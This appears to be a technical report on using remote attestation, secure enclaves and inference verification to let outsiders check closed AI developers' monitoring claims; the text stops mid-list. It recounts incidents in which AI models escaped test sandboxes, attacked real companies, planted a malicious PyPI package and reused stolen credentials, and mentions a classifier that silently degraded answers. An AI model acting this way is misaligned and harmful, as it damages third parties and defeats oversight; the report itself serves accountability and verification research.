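# Hardware verification for closed-source AI models as a complement to developer monitoring

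## What developers monitor and what outsiders cannot check

Hardware verification uses chips, sensors or other physical devices to produce evidence about what a computer ran, without relying on the operator's word. In its best-known form, remote attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software loaded on it. Researchers and companies are exploring the method for closed-source AI models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The developer of a closed-source (or closed-weight) model keeps secret its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes closed models from open ones by how people can access them. People can reach a closed model only through a controlled interface, such as a chat product or an API (a channel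 through which programs send requests), whereas anyone can download, run and alter an open one.

Requests to a closed model normally pass through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch how people use it. In this report, developer monitoring means the developer's filters, logs and investigations. Outsiders see almost none of this and mostly have to take the developer's word for it. Hardware verification might give them a reason to believe that the monitoring happens as described. It could not replace the monitoring, because a chip can report which program ran but not whether a customer is planning a cyberattack.

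### The layers of developer monitoring

Developers build the innermost safeguard into the model itself by training it on examples of refusals and rewarding it for declining dangerous requests. Some also remove weapons-related material from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes these methods in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). It concedes that nobody has shown that refusal training is reliably robust, and that a user can supply missing knowledge through the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Closed models are also vulnerable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten hostile examples, at a cost of under $0.20 through OpenAI's own API, were enough to compromise a model's safety training.

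Developers add classifiers around the model as filters. These are usually smaller models that score the user's request and the model's answer for danger and can block either one. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its generally released models ship with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, such as malware development, in real time. Developers can also control access by verifying users' identities and reserving the riskier abilities for customers they have vetted.

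A filter checks one exchange or conversation at a time. An attacker can spread the work over many accounts and make each request look harmless, so developers also investigate patterns across users. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals last revised on 19 October 2026, Anthropic reports that it has already seen coordinated and sophisticated attempts to use its systems for espionage. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, initially covering only cyberattacks on some of its products.

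The last layer covers the developer's own staff and AI agents. Anthropic has the same deadline for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI systems to search them for sabotage, theft and other misconduct by people or models. It already does part of this by reviewing the activity of its internal coding agents after the fact. In August 2026 it extended the review to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

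All of this is much more than any outsider could do, and some of it is measurably improving. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the best entries in its own bug bounties, which pay people to defeat the classifiers. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two where people had taken weeks or months. But Anthropic set the test, ran it and marked the goal as complete, and a reader of the roadmap cannot repeat any of those steps.

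### What stays out of sight

Nothing in the text a customer receives identifies the model weights that produced it. The developer could have substituted a compressed version that is cheaper to run, or a version other than the one safety testers examined. Anthropic seems to regard this as a real problem. In October 2026 it reported a prototype that checks whether outputs on its production systems come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, it began signing all internal traffic that carries the model's output, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. For now, these checks inform Anthropic but give customers and regulators no proof of which weights are running.

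The filters are designed not to cover all traffic, which makes their coverage harder to verify. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Outside testers and some early partners get models with reduced cyber safeguards, and partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, use it without those safeguards. These exemptions are sensible because testers cannot measure what a model can do while a filter blocks its answers, and people defending computer networks also need to write attack code. An accurate public claim would be that filters run on everything except a stated list of accounts, but nobody outside the company can check how long that list is.

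Outsiders can see even less of what a developer runs internally. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied the agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but it needed the companies' agreement. Developers can also decline. In September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

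Outsiders also cannot tell whether a developer has reported every incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Six weeks later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was still asking the British government what reporting requirements applied to such events and whether they were adequate. Some American states now have disclosure and audit laws, but a reporting requirement covers only events that the developer has noticed and chooses to classify as incidents.

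### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most thorough outside review of a developer so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

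The public received the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but little of the evidence for it. The terms of access let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report's opening notice states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

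Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had also read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the private text would have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

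Readers cannot see METR's evidence, and METR had limited means of knowing whether the material Anthropic gave it was complete. The second problem also affected METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which the evaluators gathered extra non-public evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. They acknowledged that such practices would not withstand a developer who set out to game the review. Signed records from the machines could help with this problem, for instance by tying a benchmark score to a particular model or a total amount of computing power to particular chips. The records would not have settled the main question, because much of the redacted evidence allowed several readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it.

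### The test incidents of 2026

The other case concerns whether a developer's own records are complete. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems. Each model had been doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires breaking into a machine and retrieving hidden information. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

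- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
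- An internal research model, which Axios, in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), described as not intended for general release, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until late July, and the two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed either. The usual filters were off, as is normal when a developer measures what a model can do. Anthropic later conceded that its internal monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those in other firms' environments, where it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

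The first account was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding anything else of similar severity. Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the events closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it judged that the models had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly, and it regretted having relied so much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

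Anthropic volunteered all of this, including the embarrassing parts, and gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. That disclosure counts in favour of developer monitoring, but an outsider cannot verify the figure of 481 million or confirm that no other store of transcripts exists. The fourth case was discovered only because someone was preparing files for an outside reader. If the machines had sealed a record at the time, an investigator could check that nothing was missing, but would still have to interpret what was there. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the setting as simulated based on that reasoning. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

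### Why developers keep secrets

The most obvious reason developers restrict outside access to closed models is theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. The risks vary with the level of access, from black-box (sending requests and reading answers) to white-box (weights, design and training data). Developers restrict access to limit these risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

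Publishing the details of a defence can also help the people it is meant to stop. Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap from the public partly for this reason, although all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the whole text. The logs that would prove a filter ran on every request also contain what customers typed, so an inspector who read them all would invade those customers' privacy. In the test incidents, Anthropic withheld most transcripts to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered.

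Competition is the reason for withholding information that outsiders find hardest to accept. The House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report in late November 2026. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He recognised the case against publication but argued that it did not justify refusing a confidential copy, which he requested by 11 December. He added that the refusal fed the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

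Byrne has the stronger argument on the narrow point, since a developer can keep a secret from the public and still share it with an overseer. But White's answer has some force, because every additional reader could leak the secret, and a leak that speeds up rival developers would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's revenue. Hardware verification is appealing because, if a machine could prove a claim about a secret without revealing the secret, the two sides would have less to disagree about, at least where the claim is specific enough for a machine to prove.

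### A proposal for models that nobody watches

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* (2026) addresses open-weight models, which, unlike closed-source models, people can run on their own machines without a developer's filters or investigators. The essay proposes that a GPU (the type of chip on which most AI models run) should load a model only if the model carries a certificate of compliance with a safety standard. It compares this to HTTPS certificates, which browsers check before treating a website's connection as secure.

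The comparison with web certificates has limits, because a web certificate ties a site's name to an encryption key, and a fraudulent site can get one as easily as an honest site. Certifying that a model is safe would require a way to determine whether it is, and the author admits that nobody has one yet. As a fallback, the author proposes certifying integrity, so that chips would accept only unaltered copies of the model its maker published. That would shut out researchers and hobbyists who fine-tune models for harmless purposes, so the author suggests applying the rule only to dangerously powerful models.

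The essay would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. One reader replied that it belongs in the chip itself, much as Apple's chips accept only software that Apple has signed. The reader also passed on a warning that attackers have probably not tested Nvidia's attestation feature much. The author, who has built a working demonstration on AMD processors, thinks the economic obstacles are larger than the technical ones because Nvidia would be limiting what its own customers can run. Gomes also wants hardware safeguards for open models, such as signed logs of training runs and limits on computing power for unverified work, but argues that no single layer is enough without institutions and legal liability behind it.

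With a closed model, the developer already decides what its machines load and customers never touch the weights, so a certificate would do little to restrain them. It might not stop a thief either, because stolen weights are an exact copy and would pass an integrity test unless the certificate also named the machines allowed to run them. The larger difference is that the chip does not have to tell safe models from dangerous ones, as it must in the proposal for open models, where there is no monitor. A closed model has a monitor, and the hardware only has to help other people decide whether they can rely on it. It can do that by reporting facts, such as which weights were loaded and whether the filter ran, while the developer's classifiers and investigators continue to judge the content. This job is narrower and more feasible, but it does not show whether the filter works well.

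### Who distrusts whom

How hard it is to produce such evidence depends a great deal on where the machines stand.

In its own data centre, the developer controls the building, the chips, the software and the weights. It worries about thieves and disloyal insiders. Anthropic added goals for physical security in October 2026 because it is building more data centres of its own. Customers, regulators and foreign governments distrust the developer itself. This setting is the most difficult for hardware verification because the company being checked can open the servers, tamper with the chips and decide which evidence leaves the building.

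Many developers rent their machines from a cloud company. The cloud company's staff could in principle copy the model's weights, and either company might read customers' data. Regulators still doubt the developer, but they may be able to check its computing use with the cloud company, which knows how many chips the developer rents and for how long. This evidence is weaker if the cloud company also profits from the developer's success. Customers can already buy some privacy protection for open models. A reader of the GPU essay described Tinfoil, a service that runs open models on attested Nvidia chips so that, if the technology has no security flaws, the host cannot read the conversation. Protecting a closed model is harder because its weights must stay hidden too.

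The third place is the customer's premises. A bank or a defence ministry that may not send its data elsewhere could ask for a locked copy of the model in its own building. Because the customer controls the machines, the developer has to worry that someone will extract the weights or switch off the filters. The customer worries that the software sends data back to the developer, or that the model is not the one it paid for. Developer monitoring is also weakest here, because the logs stay on site and the developer cannot compare activity across customers. The developer therefore wants proof too, and a chip that released the weights only while the filters were running would restore a little of the control it had when the model ran on its own servers.

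## How a chip proves what software it is running

Attestation relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. Publishers of AI models already use both. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, describes a format for signing models in which one signature covers a list of the hashes of every file in the package.

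A digital signature on a set of files ties them to a publisher, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) tells users to start by deciding whether they trust that publisher. The signature doesn't show what a particular computer is running, because the operator can check the signed files and then run something else. Remote attestation addresses this by giving the chip its own private key, which it uses to sign a list of the software it has loaded.

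### The protected area

The signed list alone does not stop the operator from changing the software afterwards or reading the machine's memory while it runs. Chip makers therefore combine attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, which is a protected area of the processor. Processing data inside an attested TEE is called confidential computing. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how an encryption engine encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

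Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for running AI models this way. (Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, supplied the test environment in the 2026 incidents.) As the paper defines a TEE, even the operating system cannot read its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and the hardware can sign a statement identifying the code it contains.

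Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software, so they could not run large language models. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that confidential virtual machines have removed most of this obstacle. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and a confidential one runs ordinary programs and hides them from the owner of the physical machine. Intel and AMD sell processors that support confidential virtual machines.

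Purely mathematical methods would avoid the need to trust a chip, but they are not practical yet. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for AI models at the scale they have in mind. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, but MIRI says this slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

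### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a server runs an approved version of its serving code, the software that takes in requests, runs the model and returns answers. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary, in which the server is the attester, the program that checks the server's evidence is the verifier, and the regulator is the relying party.

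When the server is switched on, it starts with its root of trust, a small piece of circuitry or permanent code that everyone has to trust because nothing checks it. It hashes the next program in the start-up sequence, records the hash and hands over control. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. This process is called measured boot, and the recorded hashes are called measurements.

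The measurements go into registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. When a component with hash $m$ is about to load, the register changes from its old value $R$ to

$$R' = H(R \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. A malicious program cannot remove its own trace, because the previous program recorded its hash before it started, and the register returns to its initial value only when the machine restarts.

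Measured boot records software without blocking it, whereas secure boot blocks any software the manufacturer has not signed. Ruiloba Portilla points out that the two methods have different weak points. Secure boot needs only the manufacturer's public key, which is not secret but must be impossible to overwrite. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts it can forge reports.

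The server then loads the serving code, usually as an image that packages the program with its operating system and libraries. The hardware measures this image too. The developer builds the image and calculates its hash before the server starts, so the expected value is already known.

The verifier then sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip combines the challenge with its measurements and signs the result. Without the challenge, the operator could save a good report, load different software and send the old report again. The report usually also contains a new public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE, so anyone who accepts the report can send messages that only the TEE can read.

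To trust the signature, the verifier has to know that the key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one. The manufacturer issues a certificate for each chip's key, usually through one or more intermediate keys, and the verifier follows this chain up to a manufacturer's key that it already trusts. The verifier also checks a list of keys and certificates that the manufacturer has revoked, but this doesn't catch a stolen key that nobody has reported.

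The last step is to compare the measurements with the approved values. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a separate service stores the approved values, and the verifier can pass the evidence to a checking service run by NVIDIA or Intel. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, registers its approved values with Intel's service. Using a manufacturer's service is convenient, but the same manufacturer may then make the chip, certify its key and check its evidence. A government that distrusts the manufacturer would at least want to run the verifier itself.

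Cohere told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts. If it happens only at the start, a customer has less assurance that a later request went to the machine that passed. Checking every request would fix that, but it would not catch an attacker who breaks into the approved software while it is running, because the measurements record only what the machine loaded.

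### Releasing the weights

Attestation can also control access to a model. The developer encrypts the weights so that they can be stored on an untrusted disk. It gives the key to a key broker, a program that releases the key only if it receives an acceptable report. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the broker and sends a report containing its new public key. The broker checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key, and sends the encrypted key back. Only the TEE can decrypt this key, which it uses to decrypt the weights inside its protected memory.

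The scheme's security depends on who controls the broker. The easiest choice is the cloud company's key service, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could then edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without a TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy. A developer can avoid both problems by running its own broker, but it then has to build that broker securely, including the code that checks attestations. The strictest option is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it leave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's guidance on securing model weights effectively requires this for the models whose theft would be most dangerous.

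Old software is also a risk. If the developer replaces a flawed serving image but forgets to withdraw approval of the old version, a thief can load that version, pass attestation without forging anything, receive the key and use the flaw to extract the weights.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

One example of key release is the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released as a developer preview in September 2026. It is meant for models that run on a customer's own machines. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the builder of such a model has no technical means of enforcing its contract. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that WCM "protects the model from the customer," while existing products protect the customer from the model.

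The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and specifies which measurements of the serving software are acceptable and what evidence the hardware must supply before the weights can be unlocked. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. Siddique explains the sequence in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The customer's machine asks the broker for a single-use challenge and returns a signed report containing the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the machine must also supply the GPU's evidence. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, and compares the measurement with the manifest. It then encrypts the key to the weights so that only the machine that produced the report can read it.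 This prevents an impostor from getting the key by forwarding another machine's report.

The permission also expires unless the machine renews it at agreed intervals. If it expires, the machine must stop serving the model and erase the key. This gives a developer some power to withdraw a model it can no longer reach. But Siddique acknowledges that the reference code, written in Python, cannot by itself guarantee that the key is erased from memory.

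Siddique demonstrated the central check with a small public example. The broker released the key for a request with the approved measurement. It refused a second request, whose measurement represented a modified serving stack, because that value was not on the manifest's list. The broker had been configured in advance to accept only a specific manifest. Otherwise an attacker could have presented a more permissive one signed with their own keys.

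OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The public demonstration tests much less. Pogorelec reports that it runs the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder for the key. It loads no weights and uses no TEE. The 91 accompanying tests check the protocol's logic with synthetic certificates, but do not cover the cryptographic verification of GPUs.

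Anyone can therefore confirm that the broker refuses a wrong measurement, but the demonstration gives no evidence that a real chip would keep the key secret from a customer who has the chip. To find that out, a developer would have to test the exact machines it planned to use. Even if those machines passed, an approved measurement would not show that the software is safe, as Siddique acknowledges. If the approved program can export the weights, it can still do so after attestation.

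### Extending protection to the accelerator

Most of a model's computation runs on an accelerator, such as a GPU, which is a separate chip from the central processor (CPU) and has its own memory. A TEE on the CPU does not automatically protect the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to extend the protection, and the choice depends mainly on what the accelerator can do.

If the accelerator has a complete TEE of its own, it can hold the decryption keys, and the CPU can forward encrypted data that it cannot read. None of the software on the CPU then needs protection, so an attacker has fewer components to target.

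The CPU and the accelerator can also each have a TEE. The CPU's TEE decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the accelerator and sends it to the accelerator's TEE. Cohere's service works broadly this way, combining a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The verifier has to check both chips' reports, because a genuine CPU could be connected to a GPU whose protections are off.

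An accelerator without these features can still be attached to the CPU's TEE. Either the hardware allows only the TEE to access the accelerator, or the developer treats the entire virtual machine as the TEE, which requires trusting everything in its operating system. In both cases data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is not fully secure. Some developers may have no better option for part of their hardware. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1's account of an October 2025 workshop, Google's TPU chips did not support confidential computing at the time. A developer that runs one model on several makes of chip, as Anthropic does, may be unable to offer the same proof for all of them.

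Large models raise another difficulty because they run on many accelerators at once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters would need thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory for users' conversations. These chips constantly exchange data, and anyone who can tap an unprotected link between them can read it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt traffic between the CPU and a single GPU. The direct links among GPUs would probably need similar circuits, which they thought later generations might include. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their paper, so its design does not yet cover a full-size closed model.

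### Protecting users' data and protecting the model

Confidential computing can protect users' data or a model's weights, and a product that protects one may leave the other exposed. Protecting users' data means that only the user and the running model can read the requests and answers, while protecting the weights means that the company or customer that owns the machines cannot read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent goals with separate designs. For example, a cloud company might decrypt a user's request on arrival and then forward it to a TEE that holds encrypted weights. The company could then read everything the user types, even though it could not read the weights.

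Cohere's new service is mainly meant to protect users' data, which Cohere promises to hide even from itself, while WCM is meant to protect weights. A bank that runs a locked copy of a closed model needs both kinds of protection. For such cases, Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls for mutual attestation, in which the model's provider checks the TEE before releasing the key to the weights, and the user checks that the TEE runs the approved software before sending any data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) gives a protocol for the user's half. The user's program verifies the TEE, and the request stays encrypted until it is inside. The TEE then encrypts and signs the answer before sending it out.

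One protected area can guard both the model's weights and users' queries. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that this benefits developers as well as users, since a thief would have to defeat the same protections to steal the weights.

For a closed model, however, keeping conversations private from the developer conflicts with developer monitoring. If Cohere cannot read its customers' conversations, its investigators cannot search them for signs of an attack. A developer that wants to offer this privacy and still prevent misuse has to put its filters inside the TEE and decide what information they can send out of it.

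### Attesting code that outsiders cannot read

Attestation ends with a comparison of two hashes, which is useful only to someone who knows what software the approved hash stands for. Anyone can find this out for open-source software, but the developer of a closed model can prove that its servers run the image with a certain hash without revealing what the image does. An outsider can then confirm that the software hasn't changed, but not whether it copies users' data.

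NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers closed models run on other people's machines, says that the design does not protect against a malicious image from the model's provider or an application that logs what users send. The design is meant to keep the machine's owner out and assumes that the provider's software can be trusted, but a regulator would be suspicious of the provider.

Secrecy causes less trouble for the weights, because a regulator only needs to know that they are the ones safety testers examined. The developer can give the regulator a hash of the tested weights as a commitment, and the regulator can compare it with later reports. This requires the reports to cover the weights. The measurement of a serving image normally doesn't cover them, because they are loaded after the image has started. Either the loading software must hash the weights and add the result to the report,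 or the broker must tie each key to one set of weights, as a WCM manifest allows.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic try to avoid putting secret code in the TEE. In their design, the image contains only a generic loader, which receives the model's weights and architecture as encrypted data. The loader must not contain the developer's secrets, since anyone with a copy of the image could extract them by reverse engineering. Publishing the loader therefore reveals little, and a well-made one can serve many models without frequent changes.

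A leading developer probably could not make all of its serving code public in this way. The code may contain methods for running a model faster or more cheaply than competitors can, and publishing its filters would help people evade them. The developer can instead publish a small outer layer and keep the rest secret. Anthropic has described an implementation that divides the system along these lines, although for its own security and not for outside inspection. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected area so that engineers can change it often. A small trusted loader runs in a separate virtual machine and looks like an accelerator to the rest of the system. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them. If the loader works correctly, the system's secrets stay safe whatever the rest of the software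 does.

An outsider who could read this loader's code and verify that the chip is running it would know that the loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic, but not what those programs do. For that, they would still depend on Anthropic's internal review. To be useful to a regulator, the public layer would have to enforce rules of its own. It could block all network connections except those on a published list, or record the hash of every secret program it starts. Outsiders could then be confident about where the secret code can send data and when it changes, though not about what it computes.

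Someone has to read the source code to establish what the software does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the model's owner and the cloud company share the code, so that each can check it for leaks. A regulator could extend this arrangement to an auditor, who would read the code in confidence and sign a statement approving its hash. Everyone else would then rely on the auditor's competence and independence instead of the developer's word. This is an improvement, but the auditor could disclose the code. Auditing is also laborious, because even the smallest update changes the hash and cancels the approval. An auditor could keep up with a loader that changes twice a year, but probably not with serving code that changes every day.

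The auditor reads source code, but the chip measures the program compiled from it. A dishonest developer, or an attacker who has broken into the build server, could add something during the build. Reproducible builds guard against this because the same source always produces exactly the same file, so the auditor can compile the code independently and compare the hashes. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the image. Where that is impossible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest comparing the compiled program with its source using analysis tools. Anyone can repeat the build if the code is published, and Cohere plans to release its full serving stack so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. Only the auditor can repeat the build when the code is secret, so reproducible builds make an audit more reliable but cannot replace it.

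A public log of approved measurements requires no access to the code. The developer would have to enter each new measurement in a list that nobody can alter unnoticed, and users' software would reject any server whose measurement was not on the list. A similar log exists for model signatures. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a tool for signing models, signers should watch a log for entries under their own identity, which could reveal that someone else is signing in their name.

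For a closed model, the log would show how many versions the developer had approved and when. It would also make it hard to run one version for the inspector and another for everyone else, since both would have to appear in the log. Because the entries are only hashes, nobody could tell from the log that a running version was harmful, but the log would help investigators afterwards. If customers' data leaked in March, they could demand the source code of every version logged for March, rebuild each one and check it against the log to confirm that the developer had handed over the right code.

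## Checking which model produced an answer

Attestation shows which software and weights a machine loaded. Anyone who wants to rely on an answer also needs evidence that those weights produced it. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and inference verification means checking that a given output came from a given set of weights.

Most other claims about a closed model depend on knowing which model produced an answer. If an evaluator finds in March that a model refuses to help with nerve agents, the finding applies only to the weights the evaluator tested. If the developer is serving different weights by April, the March result is no evidence about the service. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a verification workshop held in May 2026 by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, gives two practical reasons to start with this check. Current methods seem able to do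 it, and developers want it too because it could expose an insider who had tampered with a model in use.

Companies that serve models also have a financial motive to cheat. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing. It could switch to a smaller model at busy times, compress the advertised one, skip some of its layers, cut its reasoning short or reuse a stored answer to a similar question.

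### What the text alone can reveal

An auditor can check whether a provider has substituted another model, without the provider's help, by sending questions and studying the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined several such tests, including asking the model its name, comparing benchmark scores, and comparing the spread of its answers with that of a trusted copy. It describes detection as challenging with only API access, because a provider can swap models on a random fraction of requests, or recognise benchmark questions and send those to the real model.

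Honest providers also change a model's answers, which makes it harder to detect when they come from a different model. They adjust how randomly the model picks its words, penalise repetition and add their own instructions, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes these changes from partial substitution, in which a provider secretly uses another model for some queries. Honest settings shift a whole batch of answers, whereas partial substitution adds a few that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. The test detects low rates of substitution with few queries. But an auditor needs access to the advertised model to judge what it was likely to write, and a statistical test on a batch cannot show which model wrote any single answer.

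Even a perfect check on the weights would not catch every way a developer can change a model's answers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Fable, published on 9 June 2026, disclosed a classifier that would look for people using the model to develop rival language models. The system would silently give those users worse answers. After public anger, Anthropic switched to visibly passing such requests to another model, Opus 4.8.

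Anthropic had named three possible methods. Two of them, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal values to push its behaviour in some direction) and a small set of extra fine-tuned weights, change the computation, so inference verification against the published weights should fail. The third, altering the prompt, would pass that check because the original weights would have produced the worse answer. Detecting this requires the developer to commit to its hidden instructions and settings along with the weights.

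### Signing answers inside attested hardware

In this method, the developer runs the model inside a TEE, which signs each answer with a key that its attestation report authenticates. The signed record links the request and the answer to the hash of the weights. The customer verifies the report, checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the evaluator published after testing.

As with any attestation, everyone involved has to trust the chip maker, the measured software and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). A dishonest program could fetch text from a cheaper model and sign that, so auditors have to confirm that the code signs only what the weights inside the TEE produced. A signature from outside a TEE gives a customer much less assurance. Song objects that it is merely a statement by the party under suspicion.

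Computing a signature takes well under a thousandth of a second, so nearly all the overhead comes from getting the model into protected hardware. This is already practical for small models but mostly not for the largest. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary, current confidential computing does not typically suit models whose weights fill several terabytes. Song adds that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

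### Recomputing a random sample

A developer can avoid running its whole service inside TEEs if a separate machine repeats some of the work. That machine needs the approved weights, the request, the answer, the serving settings and the seed, which is the starting value for the random numbers the model uses to choose its words.

1. Soon after each answer, the developer gives the auditor a commitment to the record, so that it cannot change the record later.
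2. The auditor picks some of the commitments at random.
3. The developer sends the matching records to the separate machine, which confirms that they fit the commitments.
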